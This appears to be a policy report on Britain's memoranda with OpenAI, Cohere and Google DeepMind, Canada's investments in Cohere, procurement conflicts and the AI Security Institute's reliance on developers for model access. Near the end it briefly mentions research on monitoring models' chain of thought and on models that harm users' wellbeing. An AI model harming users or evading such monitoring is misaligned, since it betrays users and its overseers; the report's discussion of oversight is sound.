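OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026. It had planned to explore taking the first chips in the first quarter of that year. It said that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. The Guardian reported the same day that OpenAI had pulled out of a £31 billion investment in Britain. Kirkwood (2026) makes clear in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that this sum was the total of pledges by several companies, including Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. OpenAI had not given a figure for its own share.

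Energy costs could plausibly explain the pause, since electricity is one of the largest expenses of running a data centre and British prices are high, although they were also high in September 2025. Asked about the pause, Narayan replied that there had been "no change to energy pricing or the regulatory environment" since the zone's announcement, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). He evidently meant that OpenAI had other reasons. But he may have been talking about policy rather than market prices, because Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* mentioned rising energy prices as a possible factor.

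Narayan's answer also helps OpenAI's case, probably more than he intended. AI Growth Zones were supposed to bring cheaper power and faster grid connections. Seven months after the announcement, he still said that DSIT "will set up" the unit to deliver them. A company that had expected conditions to improve could fairly complain that they had not changed.

Regulation is a less convincing reason. Amanda Brock, who heads the open technology body OpenUK, told Computing that ministers' indecision over copyright and AI training was putting companies off, though she wondered whether copyright was just "a convenient excuse". The copyright dispute is mainly about copying works to train models, whereas OpenAI had announced Stargate UK as a place to run models it had already trained. Richard Whittle, who studies AI policy at the University of Salford, made the argument better in Prolific North's *‘There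 is still a strong plan for the AI Growth Zone’*. He thought Britain's rules were uncertain rather than unfavourable, and that uncertainty was terrible for investment.

OpenAI's finances probably mattered at least as much. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company was reining in its spending plans ahead of a stock market listing. This would explain the timing, which British energy prices and copyright law do not. The evidence is circumstantial, and a company can have several reasons for dropping a marginal project. The coming listing may have led OpenAI to drop a project when it did, and it may well have chosen this one because costs in Britain were high.

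Politicians mostly saw this as confirming their existing views. The Conservative Ben Spencer and the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins both blamed the conditions ministers had created for investors. Clive Lewis, a Labour MP, accused his own government of putting announcements before delivery. His criticism gained some support in July 2026, when the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (summarised for The Next Web in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

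The missing visit is embarrassing, but on its own it doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere. A prospective tenant may leave inspections until it is ready to sign a lease, and OpenAI had said only that it would explore. The missing visit reflects worse on the government, which had told the North East that the chips were coming "early next year" on the basis of such a preliminary plan.

Stan also recalled an earlier investigation that found that the site of a promised supercomputer was a scaffolding yard. This was presumably Nscale's site at Loughton in Essex, where the intended customer was Microsoft. News reports often treat the two projects as one because Nscale was behind both.

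### The position in late 2026

OpenAI has given no public sign of restarting Stargate UK. In April Narayan said Cobalt Park was talking to several alternative customers, but no replacement appears to have come forward publicly since.

Nscale's other project, at Loughton, has also lost its main customer. Microsoft had agreed to lease capacity there but withdrew in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Nscale says it remains committed to the site, but Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that grid power will not arrive there until the 2030s. This lends some support to OpenAI's complaint about conditions in Britain, though OpenAI had complained about the price of electricity, while the problem at Loughton is getting it at all.

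None of this put OpenAI in breach of the memorandum, even morally. It had agreed to work with DSIT to identify potential routes to more infrastructure, and Stargate UK was a potential route. By September 2025, before any chips were installed, OpenAI had met the literal terms of the infrastructure section.

The company is still active in Britain in other ways. It describes London as its largest research hub outside the United States. In October 2026 it joined Google DeepMind and Anthropic in backing a £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*). In November OpenAI donated £1 million to the King's Trust, a youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people learn to use AI at work. The memorandum listed skills training among the activities its collaboration "may include", but OpenAI arranged this training with a charity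 and did not need DSIT's signature.

### Measuring progress and avoiding lock-in

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, has objected that the memorandum contains no measure of progress and does not address the risk of lock-in.

The memorandum's text supports the complaint about progress. Computing had made the same point in the week of the signing, and had found the same fault in a deal the government announced with Google earlier that month. Even if nobody can set targets for exploration, the parties had promised to identify opportunities, and they could have agreed to publish a list of them by a certain date and say which ideas they had dropped and why. This would not have committed either side to buying or building anything.

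The parties agreed on no measure of success for the memorandum, so Valliance and the press judged it by its number of trials, which the parties had never promised. DSIT had no agreed measure to cite in reply. The memorandum also has no end date, so the parties will never have to decide whether it was worth renewing.

Lock-in is harder to judge because it usually builds up through ordinary work. Staff get used to one product, engineers write and test their instructions for one model, and a department connects its records to one company's systems. Each step makes switching suppliers more expensive. The memorandum includes no measures to help departments avoid this, such as using open standards or testing rival models on the same task.

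So far the risk of lock-in looks moderate. The memorandum is not exclusive, DSIT signed similar ones with OpenAI's competitors, and GDS moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's. The Ministry of Justice could probably replace ChatGPT fairly easily if its officials only use it to draft and summarise, but replacing it would be much harder if the ministry built its handling of court or prison cases around it. The memorandum can't have locked DSIT itself into much, because it led to no trials there.

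That last point offers little reassurance, because the risk would grow as soon as the memorandum started to work. The Institute's objection is therefore best read as advice about timing. A department has the most bargaining power before it depends on a supplier, so it should settle then who owns the code and what help it will get if it leaves. Those terms belong in a contract, since a memorandum could not enforce them. But DSIT could have recorded in July 2025 that it would insist on them, as the government later said it does for its AI pilots, and OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse.

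## Cohere with Britain, Canada and Quebec

Of the four AI developers with a British memorandum, Cohere is the only one that is neither American nor American-owned. Former Google researchers founded it in Toronto in 2019, and its main selling point is that customers can run its models on their own servers. Britain's dealings with Cohere have stayed small, while Canada has funded its computing, signed two memoranda with it, bought its software without competitive bidding and agreed to buy shares in it.

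### The British memorandum

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, met Keir Starmer and Mark Carney, then the British and Canadian prime ministers, in Ottawa in June 2025. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported that each government signed its own memorandum with the company. DSIT published the British text on 16 June.

The firmest promise in the UK government's text is that Cohere "will provide" its latest models and expert support to fellows on two DSIT programmes. AI Pioneer trains researchers from fields other than AI to use it on a problem of their own, and AI Global brings AI researchers to Britain from abroad. An outsider could check whether the fellows got access. The promise costs Cohere little and introduces its products to people who may later choose which models to buy.

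The rest is more tentative. Cohere and DSIT will explore AI tools for civil servants, and GDS and i.AI "may" help develop and pilot them across departments. Research with AISI is also only a possibility.

Neither DSIT nor Cohere appears to have announced an i.AI pilot since then. The MP who asked about deliverables in March 2026 did not ask about Cohere.

### A supplier's place in defence policy

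The memorandum's last section covers defence. The parties will exchange good practice and look for ways to support the use of AI, which "might include AI training and development, and informing the development of policy positions".

The text doesn't specify whose positions these are, but it most naturally means that Cohere would help the government form its own. The positions could concern how much human control an AI-assisted weapon needs, or whether classified data may leave the armed forces' servers. Cohere has a commercial interest in the second question, since a rule keeping the data on government machines would favour a company whose models run there. It also has partnerships with the defence contractors Hanwha, Saab, Thales and TKMS, according to *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026).

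Companies often try to influence policy, usually by lobbying or answering consultations. When a company lobbies, it approaches the government, and officials know it is arguing its own case. Canada also requires companies to register these contacts. Using those records, *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports 45 contacts between Cohere and federal officials by mid-September 2025, 14 of them about procurement. In a consultation, the government publishes its questions and anyone can answer.

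In the defence clause, by contrast, the government has named one supplier as a possible contributor before anyone has stated the question, and rivals and critics have no equivalent invitation. Officials may also treat the supplier's advice as help from a partner and overlook its interest in making a sale. Britain's statutory lobbying register would not record this advice, because the register covers consultants who lobby for clients, not a company's own staff.

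There is a reasonable case for the clause. Officials need technical advice, defence ministries have always asked suppliers what their equipment can do, and informing a position is very different from deciding it. DSIT also could not have given Cohere control of defence policy, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. There is no public record of Cohere informing any defence position so far. But the government could get the same expertise by asking several companies and publishing their answers, and the memorandum requires neither.

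### Canada's memoranda and contracts

Canada's June 2025 memorandum covered government operations, research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Cohere's plans for data centres. BetaKit asked whether the memorandum involved any money but had received no answer by publication.

In the second memorandum, signed on 19 August, AI minister Evan Solomon and procurement minister Joël Lightbound agreed with Cohere to explore uses of AI across the federal government and to build up Canada's ability to export AI. Promoting Cohere was part of the purpose from the start. In BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*, Solomon's press secretary linked the two aims, saying that a home-grown product gains credibility abroad when a government considers it for public use.

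She added that the government had not yet awarded any contracts through the memorandum. Cohere was already working with parts of the government. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, had given the company a contract. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, was using a Cohere model in ParlBrief, a tool that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings. In May 2025 ISED had also hosted a full-day workshop where Cohere demonstrated North, its platform for building AI agents that carry out office tasks.

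Three contracts followed within eight months of the August signing. The first, for C$339,000, let Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, use Cohere's models in CanChat, the government's in-house AI assistant. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, pointed out that this was a tiny part of the C$2.17 billion the department planned to spend on IT operations that year. The second contract was for C$1,356,000. The third gave up to 1,400 of ISED's roughly 5,900 staff access to North. The official notice, CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, lists the price as C$965,790 for a year, or about C$690 per person if ISED uses every place, although Hemmadi reported that neither side had disclosed it.

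Canada did much more than Britain to move from exploring Cohere's technology to using it, but it awarded all of these contracts without competition. The reason listed in all three official records is "exclusive rights", which trade agreements allow when only one supplier can provide what a government needs. For the first purchase, Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details* also states that only one person was capable of performing the contract.

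That is true only in the sense that nobody but Cohere can license Cohere's software. Other products could also search, summarise and draft. Many federal employees already had Microsoft Copilot, and ISED had been testing a rival platform that it built itself. The exclusive right existed because officials had already chosen a product, and they made that choice during the earlier workshops and tests. These began before the August memorandum, so the memorandum can't fully explain the choice. But it gave one candidate the backing of two ministers while officials were still testing.

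### Funder, customer and rule-maker

Canada's purchases are small beside its funding. The table shows both.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Up to C$240 million | Funding for Cohere's computing capacity |
| 6 November 2025 | C$339,000 | Shared Services Canada's first contract |
| 26 March 2026 | C$1,356,000 | Shared Services Canada's second contract |
| 31 March 2026 | C$965,790 | ISED's contract for North |
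| 29 October 2026 | Up to C$1.6 billion | Federal purchase of shares in Cohere |

The computing money was the first investment under a C$2 billion national strategy that ministers had launched the day before, according to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). The government intended it to help Cohere raise private capital for new computing capacity, and finalised the investment in March 2025.

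The share purchase is far larger. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026), a BetaKit article, describes it as probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. The purchase is part of a planned C$7 billion financing round that values Cohere at C$35.7 billion, so even the full C$1.6 billion would buy less than 5% of the company.

In return, Cohere has agreed to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, both by 2030. It will also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. The government will pay in stages and receive regular progress reports. These terms come from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

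McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the state corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose the full terms. The opposition MP Adam Chambers asked what gap the government was filling if private investors were willing to pay. His colleague Leslyn Lewis asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere or the company missed its commitments. Both questions are fair, but the second matters more because Cohere's promise to stay Canadian does little to keep it there without a penalty for leaving.

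The government is therefore Cohere's funder, customer and prospective shareholder, and it also writes the rules for AI. Some of these roles overlap at ISED, which uses North, leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute and drafts AI legislation. By September 2025 Cohere had lobbied the ISED branch that drafts the legislation. A single minister, Solomon, signed the August memorandum, promoted the share purchase and is responsible for a new regulatory framework for AI.

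In December 2025, the Canadian government signed a memorandum similar to Cohere's with Coveo, a Quebec company that sells AI-powered search (Government of Canada, 2025). This weakens the charge that the memoranda favour one domestic company, but the size of the public investment in Cohere supports it.

### Quebec's more modest agreement

In June 2026, Quebec became the first province to sign an agreement with Cohere. The Canadian Press' *Quebec partners with Canadian artificial intelligence company Cohere* (2026) reports that the province called the agreement "exploratory and structured", with no financial implications or contractual commitment. The agreement provides for workshops and discussions about what AI can do in public administration, its limits, and the conditions under which the province should deploy it.

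The minister responsible, France-Élaine Duranceau, said that working with a leading Canadian company fitted Quebec's vision of digital sovereignty. BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* noted that the province was being criticized for cost overruns on four healthcare software contracts, some involving American firms, and suggested that it may also have wanted to define its needs better before buying anything.

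It would be sensible for Quebec to use the memorandum to learn the limits of Cohere's technology, but workshops run by Cohere are an odd way to do that. Quebec would learn more by running the same exercise with a competitor, which it is free to do because it has made no financial commitment.

### Does a Canadian supplier reduce dependence?

The case for a domestic supplier became stronger after the American order against foreign access to Anthropic's models. A Canadian department that uses Cohere is less exposed to such an order and has a credible alternative when it negotiates with American companies.

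Much of this protection comes from how Cohere delivers its software. A model installed on a department's own servers can, at least technically, keep working after a dispute with the supplier, while one accessed over the internet can be cut off at once. The department would still need Cohere for new versions and support, and the contract would have to cover what happens if those stop. An American or German model installed in the same way would offer some of the same protection.

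Calling Cohere "domestic" also oversimplifies its nationality. In September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The combined business keeps the Cohere name and has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). The merger still needed regulatory approval then, as *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reported, but by 2 November McIntyre was describing the companies as recently merged.

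The German retailer Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl and is a major investor in Aleph Alpha, is leading the new financing round, and the American chip maker NVIDIA is taking part. Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). These investments don't give Germany or the United States control of Cohere, but Canada's small stake doesn't obviously give it control either. A second headquarters in Berlin is compatible with the promise to keep one in Canada.

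For Britain, Cohere is a foreign supplier like the others. Buying from it would usefully spread the risk across more countries, but would not bring the kind of sovereignty campaigners want. Britain would also be taking defence advice from a company that another government is investing in, though Canada is one of Britain's closest allies.

Cohere's technology could also fall behind. Timothy Lethbridge, a software engineering professor quoted in the University of Ottawa's *Canada partners with Cohere to explore AI in the public service*, warned that committing to one technology can be risky when the field moves so fast. A government that buys Cohere's products because they are Canadian may find it awkward to stop if a foreign model becomes much better.

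### Would Canada regulate its champion?

The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said in 2025 that the government would build Cohere and "make it a Canadian champion". When Carney announced the share purchase, he said that it was "in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". A safety rule that delayed Cohere's products could now reduce the value of a public investment, threaten promised jobs and embarrass the ministers who chose the company. Even without corruption, ministers who believe that Cohere's success serves the country will find its objections to a rule more persuasive.

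There is a precedent in Europe. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French and German national champions, Mistral and Aleph Alpha (now Cohere's partner), had lobbied against strict rules. The final Act imposed binding rules anyway, but Canada, unlike France and Germany, has no fellow member states that could outvote it.

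There is no evidence so far that Canada has weakened a rule to benefit Cohere. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed in the previous Parliament, before either memorandum. Britain hasn't passed a law on frontier AI either, though it has no comparable stake in a developer, so governments can evidently hesitate to regulate for other reasons. A national champion could also push a government towards more regulation of the wrong kind, such as strict requirements for sovereign hosting, which would burden Cohere's American rivals more than Cohere.

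The conflict also involved a government appointee, Patrick Pichette. In September 2026 Carney chose him to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that will speed up AI adoption in government and use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies. Pichette had sat on Cohere's board and urged the government to declare the company a national champion. He was also a venture capitalist at Inovia Capital, which invests in Cohere.

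MPs questioned Pichette about this on 19 November. He told them that he had left the board when he took the job and that his Inovia investments would go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks", according to *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026). The agency's chief operating officer will handle decisions involving Cohere. Pichette acknowledged that he had known about the investment talks before he joined the government, but said he had no part in Inovia's latest investment.

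These normal remedies should work for a contract that names Cohere. They work less well for general decisions, such as how much weight departments should give to Canadian ownership or to hosting models on their own servers. Those choices could be worth more to Cohere than any single contract, and they are central to Pichette's job.

The share purchase could have given Canada some leverage over safety, since the government is paying in stages and could make each payment depend on Cohere's conduct. The published commitments on jobs and computing have figures and deadlines, but Cohere has agreed only to "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute on safety. It has no published duty to submit models for testing or to act on the results.

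## Britain and Google DeepMind

Of the four British memoranda with AI developers, the one with Google DeepMind has the fullest legal terms and the clearest promise to give AISI access to a company's models. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor at DSIT, signed it with Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, and DSIT published it on 11 December 2025. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the legal party to the agreement is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Eight weeks after the memorandum's publication, Google won a government contract worth £6.9 million, so this case also shows how procurement law treats a company that is both a partner and a bidder.

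### What Google DeepMind offered

The offer to government departments is the most tentative. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud "will explore" a package called "Gemini for Government", named after Google's family of AI models. An American product of the same name combines AI tools with cloud services. The US federal purchasing agency announced that it would cost $0.47 per agency under an offer valid through 2026 (GSA, 2025).

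Google is presumably charging so little to win future business. When DSIT made an earlier agreement with Google Cloud in July 2025, Kyle complained about old suppliers that raised their maintenance prices every year, according to Computer Weekly. A department that builds its work around Gemini because it is almost free could have the same complaint once the introductory price ends.

Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini for schools, grounded in England's national curriculum. Tes' *Google seeks to develop chatbot for teachers* (2025) reported that the work would receive no public funding. Oak National Academy, a public body with its own AI lesson planner, welcomed the plan. Tes' *Warning of 'cognitive decline' if schools miss out on AI development* reported that England's largest teaching union, the NEU, criticised the government for not involving teachers in its work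 on AI.

British scientists got a firmer promise, that they "will receive priority access" to Google DeepMind's latest scientific tools. These include AlphaGenome, which helps interpret DNA, and AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses and research plans. But the parties had not settled what priority meant. In the UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth as Google DeepMind backs UK*, DSIT said that it and the company would "now work together to determine priority access". America's national laboratories also have an accelerated access programme, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. It covers AI co-scientist and was due to add AlphaEvolve, which was also promised to Britain, in early 2026.

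DSIT gave the most prominence to an automated laboratory that Google DeepMind planned to open in Britain in 2026. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) described robots that would make and analyse hundreds of materials a day. The memorandum does not mention this laboratory and commits the parties only to supporting automated laboratories in general. DSIT was otherwise more careful than it had been with OpenAI, and said the partnership "could also lead to" most of the benefits it listed.

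### Which terms were new

DSIT had used similarly neutral wording on procurement six months before the Google DeepMind memorandum. On 9 June 2025 it signed two memoranda with NVIDIA, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025). Both describe the planned activities as "without prejudice to any future procurement decisions", which favours neither side. The Google DeepMind text explicitly rules out both advantage and disadvantage, and it extends the promise to the company's affiliates, which matters because Google Cloud is the part of Google that bids for government contracts.

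The 36-month term, the clause on conflicts of interest and the clause on personal data appear to be new. None of them is in the two NVIDIA memoranda or the texts with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI. DSIT did not make them standard afterwards. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities*, signed with a voice AI company in June 2026, closes with the older, shorter wording. Google was almost certainly already competing for the £6.9 million contract when Kendall signed in December, which may be one reason for the extra care.

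The new clauses are useful but limited. The end date means the parties will have to decide whether to renew, but they agreed to no earlier review and set no measure of success. The requirement for a separate agreement covers only personal data, so it would not apply to most of the scientific datasets the parties want to prepare for AI, such as those on fusion energy.

The oddest clause concerns conflicts of interest. "Organisational conflict of interest" is a term from American federal procurement, and the British rules on conflicts do not use it. DSIT and Google DeepMind say they do not intend to do anything that could create such a conflict in a future procurement. Yet under the same document, Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to departments and i.AI while it explores a product to sell to departments. Lending engineers to a possible customer is a classic way to create such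 a conflict.

### What the Procurement Act requires

British law deals separately with what a supplier learns before a tender and with the people who influence the purchase.

Contact between departments and suppliers before a tender is legal and often sensible. Under section 16 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, a department may consult suppliers to develop its requirements, design the award criteria or prepare the tender documents. It must guard against unfair advantage, and it must either publish a notice about the consultation or explain in the tender notice why it did not. The Department for Education published a consultation notice for an online session about AI tutoring tools in February 2026, and any interested supplier could register.

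Part 5 of the *Procurement Act 2023* sets the rules on individuals' conflicts of interest. A conflict exists if a minister or anyone else acting for the department in a procurement has a personal, professional or financial interest that conflicts with the procurement. Anyone who influences a decision counts as acting in the procurement. The department must take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts and to stop them from putting any supplier at an unfair advantage or disadvantage. Before it publishes a tender, it must also write a conflicts assessment that records the conflicts it has found and what it is doing about them.

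The UK government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024) explains that this assessment must also cover circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to wrongly suspect a conflict. A department has to confirm publicly that it has prepared the assessment, but does not have to publish it.

### A worked example

Suppose a department wants a tool to sort benefit appeals. Under a memorandum, an AI company lends it two engineers for three months. They sit with caseworkers, study the files and help write the tool's requirements. A year later the department invites bids for a £5 million contract based on those requirements, and the company bids.

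The engineers influenced the requirements, and they had a financial interest because a bidder paid their salaries. UK government guidance names private sector secondees and external experts among the people a department should check for conflicts of interest. The department should therefore record the conflict and keep the engineers from scoring the bids. It could also require the bidder to keep them off its bid team.

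The company would still know more than its rivals about the caseworkers and the files. Muckle LLP, a law firm, advises departments in this position to give every bidder the same information and extra time to study the specification. The department should also look for requirements that only this company's product could meet. It must exclude the company if the company refuses to take the necessary steps or still has an unfair advantage that the department cannot remove.

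The first of two weak points is timing. The conflict rules apply to a procurement, which according to the guidance begins at the planning stage, and section 16 applies to talks held to prepare a purchase. The department could argue that the engineers were only exploring ideas and nobody was planning to buy anything yet. A memorandum that describes the work as exploration makes that argument easier.

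The second is that exclusion depends on whether the department "considers" the advantage unfair. The officials who decide may have worked well with the company for months, and they record their reasons in an unpublished file. A losing bidder can sue, normally within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about the problem, but it may never learn what the engineers did.

Adding Google DeepMind's clauses to this example would not change any of the legal duties. The parties promise that taking part in the memorandum will not disadvantage the company, but if taking part gave it an unfair advantage that nobody could remove, the statute would override that promise and require the department to exclude the company.

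The clauses are more useful where the Act's conflict rules do not apply, as with the unpaid GOV.UK assistant and exempt contracts, such as some for research. In those cases, rivals and MPs can at least quote the published statement of neutrality, and officials have a reason to keep records, though none of them could enforce it.

### Google as a bidder

Google has since taken part in two publicly well-documented government competitions, one under the Act and one exempt from it. The larger was for a tool to help council planners decide simple applications, such as those for home extensions, in about four weeks instead of eight or more. DSIT ran it for the housing ministry.

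DSIT's procurement record, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions*, dates the first tender notice to 27 October 2025, more than six weeks before the memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have shaped the original specification. However, DSIT did not finish choosing its shortlist of five until 15 December, four days after publishing the memorandum.

The tender notice, DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025), required each shortlisted bidder to build a working prototype in two weeks without pay. Its demonstration counted for 40% of the score, answers to technical questions for 40% and price for 20%. On 5 February 2026 DSIT chose Google Cloud, working with Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty. The award notice, DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), lists AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting as the losing bidders. Outsiders can learn much more from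 these notices than from the GOV.UK assistant's record.

The notices give less detail about earlier contacts. DSIT confirmed that it had prepared a conflicts assessment. It published no notice of early engagement, saying it had held only "high level" talks and was satisfied that no supplier had gained an unfair advantage. It did not name the companies involved. Google had some relevant experience, because i.AI was already testing Extract, a tool that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data. No public evidence suggests that Google's engineers helped to specify the new tool, but only the unpublished conflicts assessment could show whether DSIT looked into this.

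By June 2026, Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils were testing the prototype, and the government planned to offer it nationally from 2027. Google's *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision* describes Google Cloud as "well placed" to run it for more than 300 councils if the ministry wishes. The contract already gives the ministry options to extend the work to a national service, so Google may not have to compete again.

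The other competition was for AI tutoring tools. DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* treats the contracts as research and therefore exempt from the Act, though DSIT followed some of the Act's procedures. Officials invited selected companies to apply, and others could ask to take part. To reduce the winners' head start, DSIT planned an online "reading room" where other suppliers could see the resulting standards and the information that schools gave the winners. DSIT let suppliers keep the rights to their own prototypes.

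In June 2026 Google won one of the eight contracts, worth £360,000 including VAT, but a few weeks later it was no longer on the list. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) quotes the government as saying that it would not be right to offer one supplier "different, more preferable terms". Google did not explain its departure. The government's statement implies that Google wanted better terms and did not get them, which would be the best evidence so far that the memorandum brought it no special treatment.

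### Why AISI needs permission

Procurement law gives a department some power over Google when Google wants a contract, but AISI has no similar power when it wants to test a model. Before release, a frontier model runs only on computers that its developer controls, so outsiders need the developer to give them access. AISI could pay for access after release like any customer, but that would be too late to fix problems before the public encountered them. The public version also has safeguards that can hide the underlying model's capabilities. Testers learn more from a version without these safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

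No British law obliges a developer to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to its models, so Google DeepMind decides when AISI gets a model, for how long and in which version. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judges AISI highly effective but warns that its way of working, which relies on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the other outside experts who test Google DeepMind's models. The company could therefore still truthfully claim outside testing if its relations with AISI worsened.

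AISI has not always tested Google DeepMind's models before release. In August 2025 Google told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it that March. The memorandum's promise of "priority technical access" may have been meant to prevent a repeat. However, the UK government text does not specify whether access will come before release, how much time AISI will get, or whether the promise covers models that Google uses only internally.

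The public record does not show what priority has added. The pre-release fixes that Narayan reported to Parliament were made by OpenAI and Anthropic, whose memoranda do not promise priority. There appears to be no similar report about Google DeepMind.

The separate research agreement between AISI and the company is more specific. It covers ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. It also covers models that follow instructions correctly but harm the user's wellbeing, and simulations of how AI might affect the labour market. Isaac and Larter expect this work to produce joint publications, which outsiders could check.

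### What the dependence could do

A company that disliked an AISI report could send its next model a week later or provide a more restricted version, without refusing access outright. AISI's staff would understand this without being threatened, and might word a finding more gently, leave out the company's name or wait until a fix was ready. Waiting for a fix is often good security practice, so outsiders would find it hard to tell why AISI had waited.

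In its first results, in May 2024, AISI identified five models only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published reports that named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI can evidently name companies and keep its access to their models, but outsiders can't tell what it left out of the reports.

The dependence could also make AISI reluctant to request models that a company never plans to release, or to advise ministers that testing should be compulsory, if it expects the companies to resent this. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

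Ministers have themselves linked access to regulation. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His warning is better evidence of the link than any guess about AISI's private caution.

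Reynolds has a point, since Britain is a fairly small market and a company could release its models there late or not at all. But the EU has had binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the big American developers still sell there, although some products have arrived late. Google DeepMind would also find a British law harder to avoid than its rivals would, because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London.

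### AISI's reply

AISI has long maintained that it is not a regulator. It said so in its founding document of November 2023, adding that it would not determine government regulation and that its tests were not meant to certify any system as safe. Developers remain responsible for releasing their models. In a 2024 account of its methods, AISI said it would publish only selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. On this view, AISI withholds results under a policy it set in advance, not as a favour to a company.

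There is also a good practical case for cooperation. A company that trusts AISI can provide unreleased versions of its models and explain how its safeguards work, which a legal right of inspection might not secure. The company can also fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. The vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed are evidence for this approach.

This reply is convincing against the charge that AISI is a failed regulator, but less so on whether AISI can risk annoying the companies it depends on, especially since AISI gives "proprietary" information as one of its reasons for not publishing. AISI could ease that doubt by publishing whether it had access to each major model before release, for how many days and to which version. This would not help an attacker, and it would show whether Google DeepMind's "priority" has any practical effect.

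## OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI counts its memorandum with Britain as part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which it has sought agreements with governments around the world since May 2025. The agreements range from a $30 billion data centre project in Abu Dhabi to a plan to train civil servants in Chile. OpenAI calls almost all of them partnerships, so readers can tell little from the label about what each party has promised.

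### What OpenAI offers and what it asks for

The programme grew out of Stargate, a joint venture that plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States by 2029. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said several countries expressed interest in their own Stargate after an AI summit in Paris.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries and to give their citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture. OpenAI would also keep improving the security of its models and set up a national start-up fund with local money and its own. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". The initial goal was ten projects. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic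 AI* (2025) pointed out that expanding abroad would be one key to making the company's huge investments pay off.

Later agreements often contain much less. Greek start-ups got software credits and mentoring, but the announcement mentions no fund. Neither Greece nor Chile appears to have agreed to invest in American data centres.

### What coordination with Washington means

OpenAI promised at the launch to act "in coordination with the US government", but did not explain the phrase. In a short security paper added ten days later, it gave more detail, saying that it was talking to American agencies, including those that oversee export controls, about its foreign partnerships. One of its three guiding principles was to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so a partner state should not expect its data centre to match the best American ones.

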